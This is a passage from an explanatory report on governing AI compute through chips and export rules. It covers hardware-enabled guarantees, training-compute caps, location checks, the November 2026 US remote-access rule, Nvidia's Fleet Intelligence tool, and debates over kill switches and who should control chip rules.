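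The guarantee processor could just verify claims. For example, a developer might want to prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute, without showing anyone the model or the data. The processor would issue a signed certificate, and a regulator or rival could check the signature. With different settings, it could enforce a rule by blocking any work that would break it. Who should choose those settings is a contentious political question.

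As an intermediate option, a provider in a refusing minority could commit its chips to a rule for a fixed period and give up the power to cancel it. It could then show rivals and customers that it could not give in until the period ended. This would make its threat to refuse credible, which the Bitcoin minorities found hard to do.

To check a claim, the guarantee processor needs reliable information about the work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a system in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens. The processor then repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. It could be far less powerful than the chip it monitors. The design target is enough processing power to recheck the calculations of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

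However, Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of records a second, or a gigabyte a second for a job on 100,000 chips. The processors would therefore have to split the analysis among themselves or keep only a summary of the records.

Traffic between chips would also need encryption so that nobody could read or alter it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting everything on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Ansari considers the total overhead of passing all traffic through a guarantee processor an open question. He also notes that a single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but that the processor inside is again a single point of failure.

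David "davidad" Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, imagined chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting to an authority. Dalrymple and his co-authors now think early versions couldn't work this way. Some rules depend on facts the chip can't observe, such as a user's intentions, and at first nobody could trust the protections enough to do without inspections.

### A cap on training compute

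Suppose a rule forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount poses systemic risk. In a large training run, an H100 might average 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or about 40% of its peak. The 4,000 chips in the example would together do 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and reach the cap after 72 days, about two and a half weeks before the end of the job.

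By then each chip would have done only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the limit, so the chips need a shared count. Petrie and Aarne describe how to keep one.

At the start, the operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor takes a new session number and sets its own count to zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a FLOP count for each. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both. The sum of the list is the most compute that could have gone into the result. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would push the sum above 10²⁵ FLOP.

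A single running total would be simpler but would count some work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, B reports a total of 3,000. If A then adds its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. With a list, A appears once with 2,000 and B once with 1,000. The list takes about 28 bytes per chip, or 112 kilobytes for the job in the earlier example, which is small enough to send with the data. For a million chips it would be about 30 megabytes.

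The customer could try to get around the cap by saving the partly trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were ordinary data. The count would then restart from zero. The guarantee processor therefore needs a safeguard on incoming data. It could record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that comes in, so that an auditor could later confirm that the data did not come from an earlier training run. Alternatively, the system could delay the chips' use of large amounts of new data.

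Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap and a three-month delay. They calculate that a developer trying to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten restarts and at least 30 months, though 27 months seems closer because ten runs have only nine gaps between them. That is still a very long time in AI development, but the delay only slows a determined developer down. It would also hold up honest developers with large new data sets unless an auditor could clear the data sooner.

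The count also includes only work done on the guarantee processors, so a customer who could move the unfinished model to ordinary chips would no longer be bound by the cap.

### Where a chip is

The proposals enforce rules about location by measuring how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. GPS would be a poor way to do this, because an owner can feed a receiver false signals.

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds, and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, so the chip is usually closer than this maximum.

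In the smuggling case that CNAS describes, if the data centre was in southern Malaysia, a server in Singapore could have confirmed that the chips were nearby. If the smuggler had then taken them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, no reply could have arrived in less than 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, while a slow one might only mean that the network was busy.

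Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check works only if the private key stays in the chip, because a machine near the server with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place. The check would often identify only the country, but that is enough for many export rules, and some owners would welcome the privacy.

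A chip that fails the check keeps running. The server's operator learns that something may be wrong, and somebody then has to inspect the site, stop selling to the reseller or withhold the next operating licence. CNAS presents location checks mainly as a way to detect and deter smuggling and to learn which countries and companies the chips pass through.

A chip needs another rule to refuse by itself, such as entering a restricted mode unless a trusted server has recently confirmed its location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that switch off or limit what they do when moved to an unauthorised area. It presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, for use alongside ordinary export controls, and doesn't claim perfect security.

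A location lock also gives power to whoever runs the servers, because they could disable a chip by ignoring its signals. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous and letting chips accept confirmation from several countries' servers.

### How close the designs are to use

The H100 already had much of what a basic operating licence needs in 2024. Its security features include signed firmware and protection against installing older versions, and Petrie infers from these that it also has the necessary secure memory. The H100 can sign statements about its own state, and it has counters for the calculations it performs, though Nvidia meant these for debugging. Petrie estimated in 2024 that manufacturers could add licences to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, because the chips run only firmware that it has signed.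 Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development.

The table separates the parts already on chips from those that firmware could add and those that would need new hardware. It draws on the three designs and Ansari's survey.

| | Operating licence | Location check | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the H100 now | Signed firmware, protection against old versions | Secret key and signed statements of identity | Counters for calculations |
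| Firmware could add | Licence check and count of clock cycles | Signed replies to timed signals, and a location lock | Licences that depend on an audit of past work |
| New hardware could add | Thousands of separate security blocks | Better protection for the secret key | Guarantee processor and secure enclosure |

The new hardware can sometimes sit outside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne see the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, as the most promising place for a guarantee processor that outside companies could develop. Data-centre owners can replace the card without touching the AI chip, and Amazon already builds its own. Traffic between servers passes through the card, which may also be able to read the AI chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could begin within two to four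 years if the parts fit existing data centres easily. A design inside the AI chip would be more secure but would depend on the chip's manufacturer.

Software can also record what a chip has run and have the hardware sign the record, but it can't stop the owner from running something else without the software. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia's version, then in early release, worked only within a single server. In April 2026, Ansari still considered this limit on scale the main problem, relying on related work from 2025.

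Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms for AI governance as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Refusal by cloud providers is deployable now. Location checks in software are near-term. Off-switches, compute counters on the chip and FlexHEG's verified claims all need research and development. Chip-enforced limits on the links between chips are speculative, as is a system in which several governments must approve each training run.

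Ansari based these ratings on published work, without building or testing anything himself, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them fully. Sastry and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to governing compute, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Chip-level refusal is therefore much less developed than provider-level refusal, though its supporters expect it to reach further once it works.

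In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They then ask which task becomes impossible first as dangerous work needs less compute. They do not rate how ready each mechanism is.

They expect control of known chips to keep working, because inspectors and devices can monitor each chip individually however small the forbidden job becomes. Their confidence rests only partly on the chips, since the system they judge sufficient also includes inspectors with access to the hardware, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If doubts remain, somebody cuts the power to the building. Seven of the eight proposals would send inspectors to data centres, while four include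 kill switches and three include licences in firmware.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first. They cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The 4,000-chip job would fit in a building well below that size. An operating licence could stop the job without anyone finding the building, but only if the chips needed one to run.

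## The view that refusal needs a government or a dominant supplier behind it

People who hold this view doubt that goodwill is enough to make chip companies build operating licences into their products or cloud providers turn away paying customers, because a provider that refuses a job on principle usually loses it to a competitor. They expect refusal to last only where someone with power over the supply of chips makes it a condition of getting them. A government that licenses exports has that power, and a supplier that buyers can't do without might have it too. Because AI chips are scarce, even an operator who dislikes the rule may accept it to get the next delivery.

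### How Chinese demand moved to rented chips

Much of the case rests on what happened after the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand from China fell, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Companies built data centres there and rented the chips to Chinese customers who couldn't legally buy them. Some chips probably went on to China illegally, but the article suggests there was little reason to take that risk when renting seemed lawful.

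An October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out a chip's computing power. Data centre operators therefore had no clear legal duty to refuse Chinese customers, and many of their data centres existed to serve them. If the large American providers had voluntarily refused these customers, the work could still have gone to Malaysia.

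At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In his opening statement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply fully with it (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). With that understanding of its role, Nvidia is not offering to refuse anything the law allows.

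### The American rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, responded to the rental trade in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. His undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling, had drawn attention to how Nvidia's chips reached China.

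Accounts of the rule give several dates for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), came out a day before the rule's text. Most of the later dates come from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the international law firm Morrison Foerster. The deadlines for shipments and existing services are based on the 30 and 90 days that the rule allows.

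| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | The Bureau announces the rule |
| 16 November 2026 | The Bureau files the text for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The Federal Register publishes the rule, and it takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must have arrived to qualify for the old rules |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit must have a licence |

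A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

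Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. An aggregate TPP of 12 million is equivalent to just under 760 H100s, close to the press estimate of 750.

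The law firms describe a limit on how much computing power a customer can access, and don't mention how long the customer uses it. Renting 800 H100s for an afternoon would exceed the limit, while a company with 700 would stay under it and still reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months, at the speed assumed earlier for a large training run.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. The limit on small orders that companies could export without a licence would have been more than twice as high under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

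### How the rule reaches an operator

Suppose a neocloud in Norway orders 10,000 H100s from a server maker. The server maker must ask whether the neocloud's customers include restricted companies. It can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. If the neocloud won't or can't give enough information, the Bureau presumes that the server maker knows of a restricted use unless the server maker resolves the doubt, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review reports that the Bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that a data centre makes on its own customers.

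The neocloud says it has no restricted customers, and the sale goes ahead without a licence. The server maker must still tell the neocloud that serving such customers above the limit later would require a licence.

A year later, the company that wants 4,000 chips for its training run, which has a Chinese parent, approaches the neocloud. The chips would stay in the same racks in Norway, but the Bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covers. The neocloud therefore needs a licence before it can accept the job. WilmerHale notes that this duty covers anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The duty also applies to foreign data centres run by American companies.

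In this way, a condition on a sale can bind an operator that never agreed to refuse anyone. Putting the chips into foreign-made equipment doesn't remove the condition. Many export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small American component, but this one does not, according to Morrison Foerster.

The neocloud might try to divide the job among six sites with 667 chips each. Each site would be under the limit, but the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Sites working on a single training run would probably count as linked, but six unrelated operators, each answering chatbot queries for the same customer, might not.

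Checking the customer's own nationality is not enough either, because the rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train models for a restricted company or to supply models to one. The neocloud therefore has to know something about its customers' customers, and the server maker has to know whether the neocloud has that information.

If the neocloud takes the job anyway, the chips will still run it, so enforcement depends on penalties and on the operator's need for more chips. Data centres that already serve restricted companies must get a licence within the 90 days or "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster.

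That is a serious threat to a company that wants to stay in business. If the world's AI compute kept growing at its recent rate, an operator that bought nothing for two years would lose about 90% of its share of the total. The threat would matter much less to an operator with one very profitable customer and no plans to expand.

### Which customers and countries fall under it

For large data centres, the new limit is much stricter than an earlier test. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau says that suppliers already needed a licence if a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute. Under that test, a Chinese company could have rented 40,000 of the H100s in a 100,000-chip building without the supplier needing a licence. The new limit allows it less than 1% of the chips. At a site with 1,000 chips, the earlier test is stricter,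 since renting 501 would require a licence.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to the Bureau. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it can't generate new content. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent several thousand chips in Norway to decide which shoes to show its customers. It would lose the exemption if it used some of them to train a language model, so the operator has to find out what the chips are doing.

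A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

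Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to the Bureau every month. Amazon could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. As a result, American companies may end up with more of the region's compute, which would make later rules easier to enforce but would be unlikely to make Malaysia like them.

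The Commerce Department also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, it could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. So a government that has signed no agreement on AI chips could still face pressure to make its data centres comply.

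The rule also applies further up the supply chain. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were for data centres unless they could show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to do so. Designers based outside an approved set of countries suffer most. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers in Israel, for example, unless they already have individual approval. The rule therefore makes it harder for a new designer to supply operators who have rejected the American conditions.

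### Doubts about the legal basis

WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority for all of this. Export law covers goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip's computing power is a service. The Bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

The Bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it has not become law. By supporting the bill, the Bureau gave its opponents a good argument that it didn't already have that power. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence for established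 data centres would lift.

Lawyers also object to the Bureau's claim that supplying chips to foreign data centres so that they could serve Chinese companies was already illegal in some cases under the 2023 rule. The Bureau invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its statements about earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats the claim as close to a trick. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had still told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips if they otherwise followed the regulations.

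A lawsuit could succeed without undoing the whole rule. The Bureau's power over physical exports is much better established than its power over services, so a court might free operators from the duty to seek a licence but leave the suppliers' duties in place. The Norwegian neocloud could then accept the Chinese customer without breaking the rule, but would have trouble buying its next 10,000 chips.

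Government policy could change before any court ruled. The press release describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about issuing the rule. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the same administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which is more advanced than its H100, to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

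Even those permitted sales carried conditions on use. Under January's requirements (Federal Register, 2026), the buyer had to screen its remote users, the applicant had to list those connected to China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory had to test each shipment. A government can impose such conditions because it controls the sale, but it can also decide that the revenue matters more than refusing the sale.

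### Nvidia's conditions for its customers

A dominant supplier can impose conditions without waiting for a law. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that Nvidia had limited the percentage of chips that data centres could rent out to develop Chinese AI, but gives no figure. A percentage limit would have the same weakness as the older export test, since even a small fraction of a very large data centre may be enough for a training run.

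Nvidia announced a second condition on 30 November 2026. It will make neoclouds based outside the United States run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks their stock of chips and each chip's location, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the company will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still in authorised places.

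Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the data centre's servers to read information from the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence works on three generations of chips, beginning with the one that includes the H100. For the two newer generations, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

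The tool reports on chips but does not stop them from running. As TecnoAndroid points out, it also cannot show Nvidia who is using them, so a Chinese customer could rent a correctly located chip in Norway without triggering an alert. Any refusal would have to come from Nvidia, which could decline to sell more chips to an operator whose records looked wrong.

Nvidia has not said that it will do so. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid found no timetable. Complying should be cheap for honest operators because the tool is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, which also reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the installed base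 was equivalent to about 12 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the tool covers perhaps only 1 or 2% of it.

The announcement came eleven days after the government's rule took effect and a day before House lawmakers questioned Huang in private, so it is weak evidence that a supplier would do this without government pressure. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that at the Senate hearing two days after that session, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him admitting that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

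Some lawmakers judged Nvidia's record more harshly. After hearing Huang and Nvidia's general counsel in private, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip maker. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Huang of lying about smuggling to protect sales. Huang denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Even if he is right, chips still reached China, so Nvidia's judgement of its customers was a poor safeguard.

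Nvidia has a commercial as well as a political reason to support legislation that would give the remote-access rule explicit authority. If Nvidia alone imposed a limit on Chinese customers, an operator could look for chips from AMD, but a law would apply to AMD too.

### Bills that would put conditions in the chip

Several bills would make Congress less dependent on the administration and the suppliers. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chip sales to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors, according to The Business Times. Checks on where chips are would then no longer depend on which customers Nvidia chose to monitor.

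The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the time of the December hearing. The Business Times expected Republican leaders to consider adding tougher controls to the annual defence bill, because Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could then write their own. Similar efforts have failed before. Congress dropped the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, from the previous year's final defence bill. Warren told the hearing that Huang had lobbied hard against the 2026 restrictions, and that she and others were working to pass them before the end of the year.

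The chip industry objects to the Chip Security Act on technical grounds. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that he called new, untested and potentially infeasible. He also said that rushing them into law could damage trust in American chips abroad.

Part of this objection has since weakened. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May, and by November operators were using it on a large number of working chips, so it is hard to call all location tracking untested. But these operators installed the software themselves. A law against smuggling has to deal with owners who would remove it, and nobody has shown at this scale that a chip's location check would keep working if the owner tried to disable it.

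Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence. The tracking rules resemble the Chip Security Act, but the startup rules would go further by backing chip-level refusal with law.

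Petrie's design for operating licences needs the manufacturer to sign new firmware. Without a legal requirement, a manufacturer has little reason to sell a chip that can refuse to run for its owner while its competitors sell chips that can't. Foster's plan would deal with this difficulty. If every American supplier had to sell such chips, buyers could avoid them only by switching to a foreign brand.

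A chip that passed a start-up check in Norway, however, could then run any job until the next restart, including one for a restricted customer. The licence could stop a job partway through only if it expired while the chip was working, as it does in Petrie's design.

### Whether this counts as enforcement by a minority

Nvidia alone sells most new AI chips, and an independent neocloud depends on it even more than its overall market share suggests. If Google and Amazon keep their chips for their own data centres, a neocloud can only buy from the other suppliers in the earlier table, which are Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia has about 89% of their combined supply. An operator that rejected Nvidia's conditions would have to compete for the remaining 11%, and AMD and Huawei may not be able to deliver enough chips in time. If AMD alone imposed the same conditions, most of its customers could go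 to Nvidia.

The government's rule covers a larger share of the market than Nvidia could alone, because it also applies to other American designers. Every company in that table except Huawei is American, and together the American companies accounted for about 97% of new supply. If all their chips meet the rule's technical definition, the government has power over nearly the whole market without owning much compute itself.

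The November rule is therefore hard to count as a success for a refusing minority. The indifferent people in Taleb's example comply because they lose little by it. A Malaysian data centre built for Chinese customers may lose most of its business by complying, but it complies anyway because it needs American chips.

A minority could still have some influence within this system. Under the rule, an operator may serve restricted companies below the limit, or above it with a licence. To do so, it has to trace who owns its customers, add up TPP across linked sites and watch for changes. An operator with only a few such customers may find it simpler to turn them all away, and so refuse more work than the law requires.

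## The view that such controls should not be built

The United States can use its control of chip exports to influence which customers a data centre in Norway serves. Some people think nobody should have this power over computing, however sensible the first rules are. Others expect controls inside chips to create security holes or make foreign buyers suspicious. Cloud providers that agree among themselves to refuse a customer may also be breaking competition law.

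### Who writes the chip's rules

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the FlexHEG hardware, which checks and blocks work on a chip, concede that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips. Today, a government that wants to stop a company from computing has to find its machines and get somebody to switch them off, and the company can go to court in the meantime. If the company's chips need a new operating licence every week, an official can stop them by not renewing it.

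Licences also let an authority single out one company, whereas a cap on training compute treats all owners alike, at least on paper. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that governments could still aim a general rule at a particular target, for instance by slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country.

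They propose that several governments should have to agree before the rules can change.

1. A few major states or blocs become "approvers". The manufacturer puts each approver's public key into the chip during assembly.
2. To change the rules, all the approvers sign a firmware update. The chip rejects an update that lacks a signature.
3. Each update expires, perhaps after three months. A chip without a newer one then locks, so no owner can stay on the old rules.
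4. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Unanimity makes abuse harder, because a rule that served one government's politics would need its rivals' signatures. But it also lets the government least worried about a danger decide whether there is a rule against it. Voting would be quicker, but major states would want enough votes to block a rule. If passing a rule took seven votes out of ten, a state would need four to block it. Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, which is too few because the other seven votes could still pass the rule.

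The table works out what different numbers of signatures would mean with three approvers.

| Signatures needed | To change the rules | To extend the current rules | To license one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any approver can impose a rule | Any approver can keep the old rules alive | The chip stops only if all three refuse |
| Two of three | Two can overrule the third | Two can let every chip lock | The chip stops if two refuse |
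| All three | Each has a veto | Any one can let every chip lock | Any one can stop the chip |

The hardest question to settle is how many approvers must sign an extension. If one signature is enough, an approver could sign a strict new update with the others and then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Chips could report which version they run to reveal this, but an owner might hide some chips by claiming they had gone missing in transit. If two signatures are needed, two approvers could threaten to let every chip lock unless the third made concessions.

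Requiring only one of three signatures for an individual licence protects users best. It would also defeat the American export rule if Washington and Beijing were both approvers, because Beijing could license a Chinese company that Washington had refused.

All of this mainly protects governments from one another. It does less for a citizen or company whose own government is an approver, since three governments can agree on a rule that suits them and harms their critics. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reply that a determined government doesn't need special chips to do this. It could let only licensed cloud providers buy AI chips and order them to monitor their customers, which would probably reveal more than a chip that checks a rule locally. Petrie and colleagues also propose keeping the mechanism out of personal devices and setting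 legal, perhaps constitutional, limits on the rules.

That is a good answer to the fear of surveillance. It is a weaker answer to the original complaint, which was that control by signature takes much less effort than supervising every provider. Supervision requires a large staff, and providers can resist or go to the press.

Other safeguards have drawbacks too. If rules could only be loosened, nobody could tighten them later to abuse users, but nobody could tighten them to deal with a new danger either. A permanent right to fall back on minimal rules would protect owners, but Petrie and Aarne admit that the minimum is hard to choose. One that allows too much would leave little to govern, while one that allows too little would hardly help owners.

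Governments could avoid most of the problem by using chips that can verify claims but can't block computation. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to argue that an agreement based on verification would probably also be more stable.

In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth *U* and losing it is worth nothing. The race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *d*. If it doesn't, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability *p*. A bloc therefore gains by cheating when *U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* is greater than 1. With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, *p* has to exceed 74%.

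If the chips only verify compliance, the other bloc can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps *p* fairly close to 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, a bloc can secretly break the controls on its own chips while its rival's chips still block forbidden work. The cheating bloc can also refuse to sign any update that would remove its rival's controls. If that raised *p* to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08, slightly more than keeping the agreement.

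In the model, losing the race is at least as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is unrealistic and that a more realistic value could make cheating more tempting. Both helped design chips that could refuse work, but they still expect an agreement to last longer if the chips don't refuse anything.

### A switch that an attacker could reach

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia rejected proposals for controls that could disable a GPU remotely. Its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, and the company argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point of attack. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

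Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain a key to read them. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government dropped the programme after a public outcry.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, which might stop it from selling some chips. Part of its argument also concerns hidden controls, and an operating licence would not be hidden. But the point about a single target also applies to controls that users know about. An attacker could steal the regulator's signing key, or keep the regulator offline so that it couldn't license any chips. If licences lasted a week, as in Petrie's example, an outage of more than a week would stop the chips of every owner without spare licences.

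FlexHEG's designers have partial answers. They would publish the design so that outsiders could look for flaws. They would also separate the guarantee processor from the circuit that destroys a chip's secrets after tampering, so that nobody could trigger that circuit remotely. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that an extra processor with deep access to the chip gives attackers another target, but they expect the enclosure and encryption to prevent other attacks that work today.

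The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, gives a different reply in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the American bill of that name on tracking exported chips. It argues that the software for a location check can't slow a chip down, disable it or see what it computes. The chip company would receive the results, and would tell the authorities only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

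The group claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one, and a later law could require it. The group also expects a location check to place a chip within about 50 miles, not just in the right country. To prove that, a signal would have to make the round trip in roughly half a millisecond, so a server would have to be nearby.

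The reply shows that a location check need not be a kill switch. But this doesn't defend operating licences, because a check that can't stop a chip also can't block work from running on it.

Nvidia's position has also become less clear. Its 2025 post accepted optional software that customers control, such as an app that lets owners track their phones. Its Fleet Intelligence tool is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States, although it can't disable a chip.

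### China and the H20

A foreign government has an additional reason to worry, because its rivals may hold the keys. Soon after the United States lifted an effective ban on selling Nvidia's H20, a less advanced AI chip, to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. At the meeting on 31 July 2025, the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

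Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

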